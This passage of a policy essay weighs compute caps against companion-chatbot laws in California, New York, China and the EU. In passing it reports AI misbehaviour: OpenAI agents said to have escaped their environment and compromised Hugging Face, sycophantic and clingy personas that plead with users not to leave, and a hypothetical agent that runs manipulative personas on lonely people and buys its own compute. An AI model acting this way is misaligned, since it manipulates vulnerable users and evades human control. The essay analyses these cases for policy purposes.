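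Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what models learn later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with a capability index that Anthropic calculates from benchmarks.

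| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit just below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's other two objections are summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). He argues that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause misaligned behaviour.

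### Perplexity and persona

Neither side in this exchange was discussing companions, but we can still ask whether their measures would detect a change of persona. Perplexity would not, because developers calculate it for the base model, before the post-training that gives a chatbot its manner. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published figures even measure the prediction of computer code. The sycophantic GPT-4o and the version that replaced it would presumably have had the same perplexity, and the two earlier versions that differed in persuasiveness probably would have too.

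The measure would also have shown little of the change that upset GPT-4o's users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training.

Kaplan's broader alternative is to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the labs. These metrics don't measure influence on users either. The capability index relies on benchmarks, and some standard benchmarks missed the errors that warmth training caused.

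A limit on pre-training could make charming models more common. If labs couldn't compete by building larger base models, they would have more reason to compete on post-training, where they set a model's tone and can reward it for pleasing people. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning concerns misalignment in general, so applying it to engagement is speculative.

The proposals mainly target other dangers, so it would be unfair to call them failures if they do nothing about companion chatbots such as Replika. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is about superintelligence and human control. Kaplan's stated concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight. Both arose from incidents such as the one described in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face,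 a site that hosts AI models.

### The case for a cap

Capping capability could still limit social influence. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and a persona may gain more from a better model than from a weaker one.

A stronger agent might also look for lonely people online, open accounts, invent a suitable character for each person and keep thousands of conversations going for months. It could compare the results, drop the characters that didn't work, and use the money it made to rent more computers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios. GPT-J could have written one character's lines, but it could not have planned or run the whole operation. ChatGPT 5.2 has already written a persona good enough to confuse judges in a small Turing test.

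A cap would be easier to supervise as well. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, whereas there are hundreds of companion apps.

However, people can do the planning that a weak model can't, as Chai's staff did with GPT-J. A cap on new models would also leave existing ones in circulation. Anyone who has downloaded the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama can make it friendlier, and Meta can't take the copies back.

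The argument for a capability cap is therefore much stronger for autonomous persuasion campaigns than for companion apps. No one has yet measured how much influence such a campaign would have, and existing experiments provide little evidence about it because participants talked with an AI that researchers had set up and instructed.

### What California and New York require

Companion laws instead define a product by its function. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) covers any AI system that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition contains no parameter count or compute figure. A character running on GPT-J would qualify, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT arguably would too. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video game characters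 and smart speakers.

SB 243 has applied since January 2026. Its duties are fairly modest:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is AI.
- The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

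New York's law took effect two months earlier. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must tell both adults and minors that they aren't communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* adds that operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help.

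New York's definition is narrower than California's. It covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining dialogue about personal matters. A company could argue that a companion without memory is not covered, even though memory made little difference to attachment in the steering trial. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that the law also excludes systems used primarily for research or technical assistance.

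Neither law restricts the techniques that keep people talking. An early version of SB 243 would have barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, but legislators dropped that provision. The version analysed by the California Assembly also required regular third-party audits and public summaries of the findings. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and some supporters withdrew as a result.

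### Rules on flattery and farewells

A bill introduced in New York in January 2026 comes much closer to regulating charisma itself. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) would stop operators from offering minors a chatbot that:

- suggests it is human, alive or has human emotions
- claims a personal relationship with the user
- flatters the user or makes emotional appeals
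- asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- encourages secrecy or isolation
- puts engagement above its own safety guardrails

It would cover nearly every conversational AI system, not only companions, and would take effect in January 2027.

Several of these clauses match harms that researchers or reporters have documented. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is plainly an emotional appeal. If Big sis Billie's user had been a minor, the character would have broken the rule on claiming to be human and probably the one on claiming a relationship. But the most effective farewell in the Harvard experiment, in which the character said only that it had one more thing to mention, might be legal. The engagement clause would not prohibit Chai's method as long as the system stayed within its guardrails.

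Other clauses could backfire. The bill would bar a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being that it learned more than twelve hours earlier. This protects privacy and makes a character seem less intimate, but because the clause has no exception for safety, it could also prevent the chatbot from connecting a worrying message on Monday with another on Tuesday. The ban on sycophancy could lead chatbots to withhold validation that users deserve, as most models in *FIGS* did when instructed to be accurate.

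In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed the most direct rule on farewells, in draft measures on humanlike AI. Services would not be allowed to obstruct a user who asks to leave. The draft would also prohibit them from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Services would need a security assessment once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This is also a size threshold, but it counts the people a service could influence rather than the computation behind it, so Chai would have easily exceeded it with GPT-J.

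| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 bill | China, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | If users could be misled | At the start and every three hours | No claims to minors of being human | At first use, with a break reminder after two hours |
| Minors | Three-hourly reminders, limits on sexual content | No separate rules | Ban on many companion features | Special mode, guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
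| Crisis response | Published protocol and referrals | Detection and referrals | No content promoting suicide or self-harm | A person takes over if a user explicitly mentions suicide |
| Engagement tactics | No rule | No rule | No flattery or emotional appeals to minors | No obstruction of users who want to leave, no design for dependence |

The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems of any size from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A character that pressured a suicidal user might meet that test, but keeping someone in a chat for another minute almost certainly wouldn't.

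### Evidence that the rules work

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state assemblymember Alex Bores defended New York's reminders by arguing that people start to treat an AI as human even when they know what it is, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". This is plausible, but most of the relevant evidence is discouraging. Chail still believed in his relationship with Sarai after it told him it was a robot, and participants in the steering trial grew attached to what they knew was an AI.

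Most conversations will also be too short to trigger a second notice. Chai reported an average session of 90 minutes in 2025, half the three-hour interval set by law, so the reminder would reach only unusually heavy users. They may need it most, but a single line of text seems a weak remedy for someone who has been talking to a character for hours.

Crisis referrals have a clearer purpose, since they tell people in danger where to find help. But a count of referrals, such as the one OpenAI cites in the Raine case, doesn't show that they helped.

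California's official data may repeat this problem. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. They don't have to report what happened to the users. If one app makes 10,000 referrals and another makes 1,000, the first may have more users, more distressed users, a better detector or a character that makes people feel worse. Reporting the number of users and the detector's error rate would at least narrow down the possible explanations.

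Comparing California with other states won't settle the question either, because a company may give users in every state the same updated app. Operators could run a better test by showing a randomly chosen half of adult users more frequent reminders than the law requires, then comparing the two groups' time spent on the app, distress and contact with other people.

### Penalties and lawsuits

In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). Penalties there reach $15,000 a day and go to a suicide prevention fund (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). The 2026 bill would allow up to $25,000 per violation and let the attorney general ask a court to order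 the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could include a reward model.

A company with tens of millions of dollars in revenue can afford a penalty of $15,000 a day for a while, but it adds up to almost $5.5 million a year. Complying with a notice rule costs far less, so the penalty is probably large enough to make companies comply with the duties New York imposes. It would be less likely to deter a company from violating a ban on features that bring in most of its revenue.

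Little enforcement of either law has become public. The best-known cases, which families and states have brought against Character.AI and OpenAI, rely on older law. Some of these cases helped prompt the new laws, and such cases may still do more than the laws to change companies' behaviour. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025 while facing lawsuits, although SB 243 does not require this.

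### Free speech and privacy

American courts generally allow governments to require plain factual statements about a product, so the disclosure rules are fairly safe. Laws that restrict speech because of its content are much harder to defend. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it applied a more lenient standard and upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. A ban on flattering minors falls somewhere between those two laws. The ruling in the Character.AI case left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

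Broad rules may also take away something useful. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors using these products. Under such a ban, an isolated teenager could lose a character they find comforting and still have no friend to talk to.

Protecting minors also affects the privacy of adults. SB 243's special duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask. The New York bill removes that incentive. An operator would have to check users' ages, rather than accept their word that they were adults, before offering restricted features such as an AI that expresses opinions or compliments them. It would have to delete the information from the check immediately and offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps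 the user anonymous.

To detect a crisis, software and sometimes people must examine very private conversations. China's draft goes further and would have providers assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. A company that wanted to increase dependence could use the same information.

### Models that people run themselves

Companion-chatbot laws apply only where there is an operator to regulate. SB 243 defines an operator as a person who makes a companion platform available to a user in California. That includes a company that hosts an open-weight model of any size, but not someone who downloads a model and writes a character for their own use. In that case there is no platform, and nobody else to issue a reminder or call for help.

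People can run language models on their own computers. Stored at four bits (half a byte) per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on an expensive desktop computer. The user can also delete any safety instructions and apply someone else's fine-tuning.

A compute threshold doesn't help here because both models are below it. A cap that excluded the smaller model would have to be under 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold, and would apply only to models not yet released.

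Most people still use apps, which are easier to install, work on a phone and offer thousands of ready-made characters. So for now, a law on operators can cover most companion use, but not models that people run privately. Strict rules might push some users towards these local models, and those most attached to a character would have the strongest reason to switch. They would lose the crisis referrals along with the restrictions. No one seems to have measured how many people would switch, but users' reactions to Replika's 2023 update and the retirement of GPT-4o suggest that some would go to considerable trouble to keep a familiar companion.
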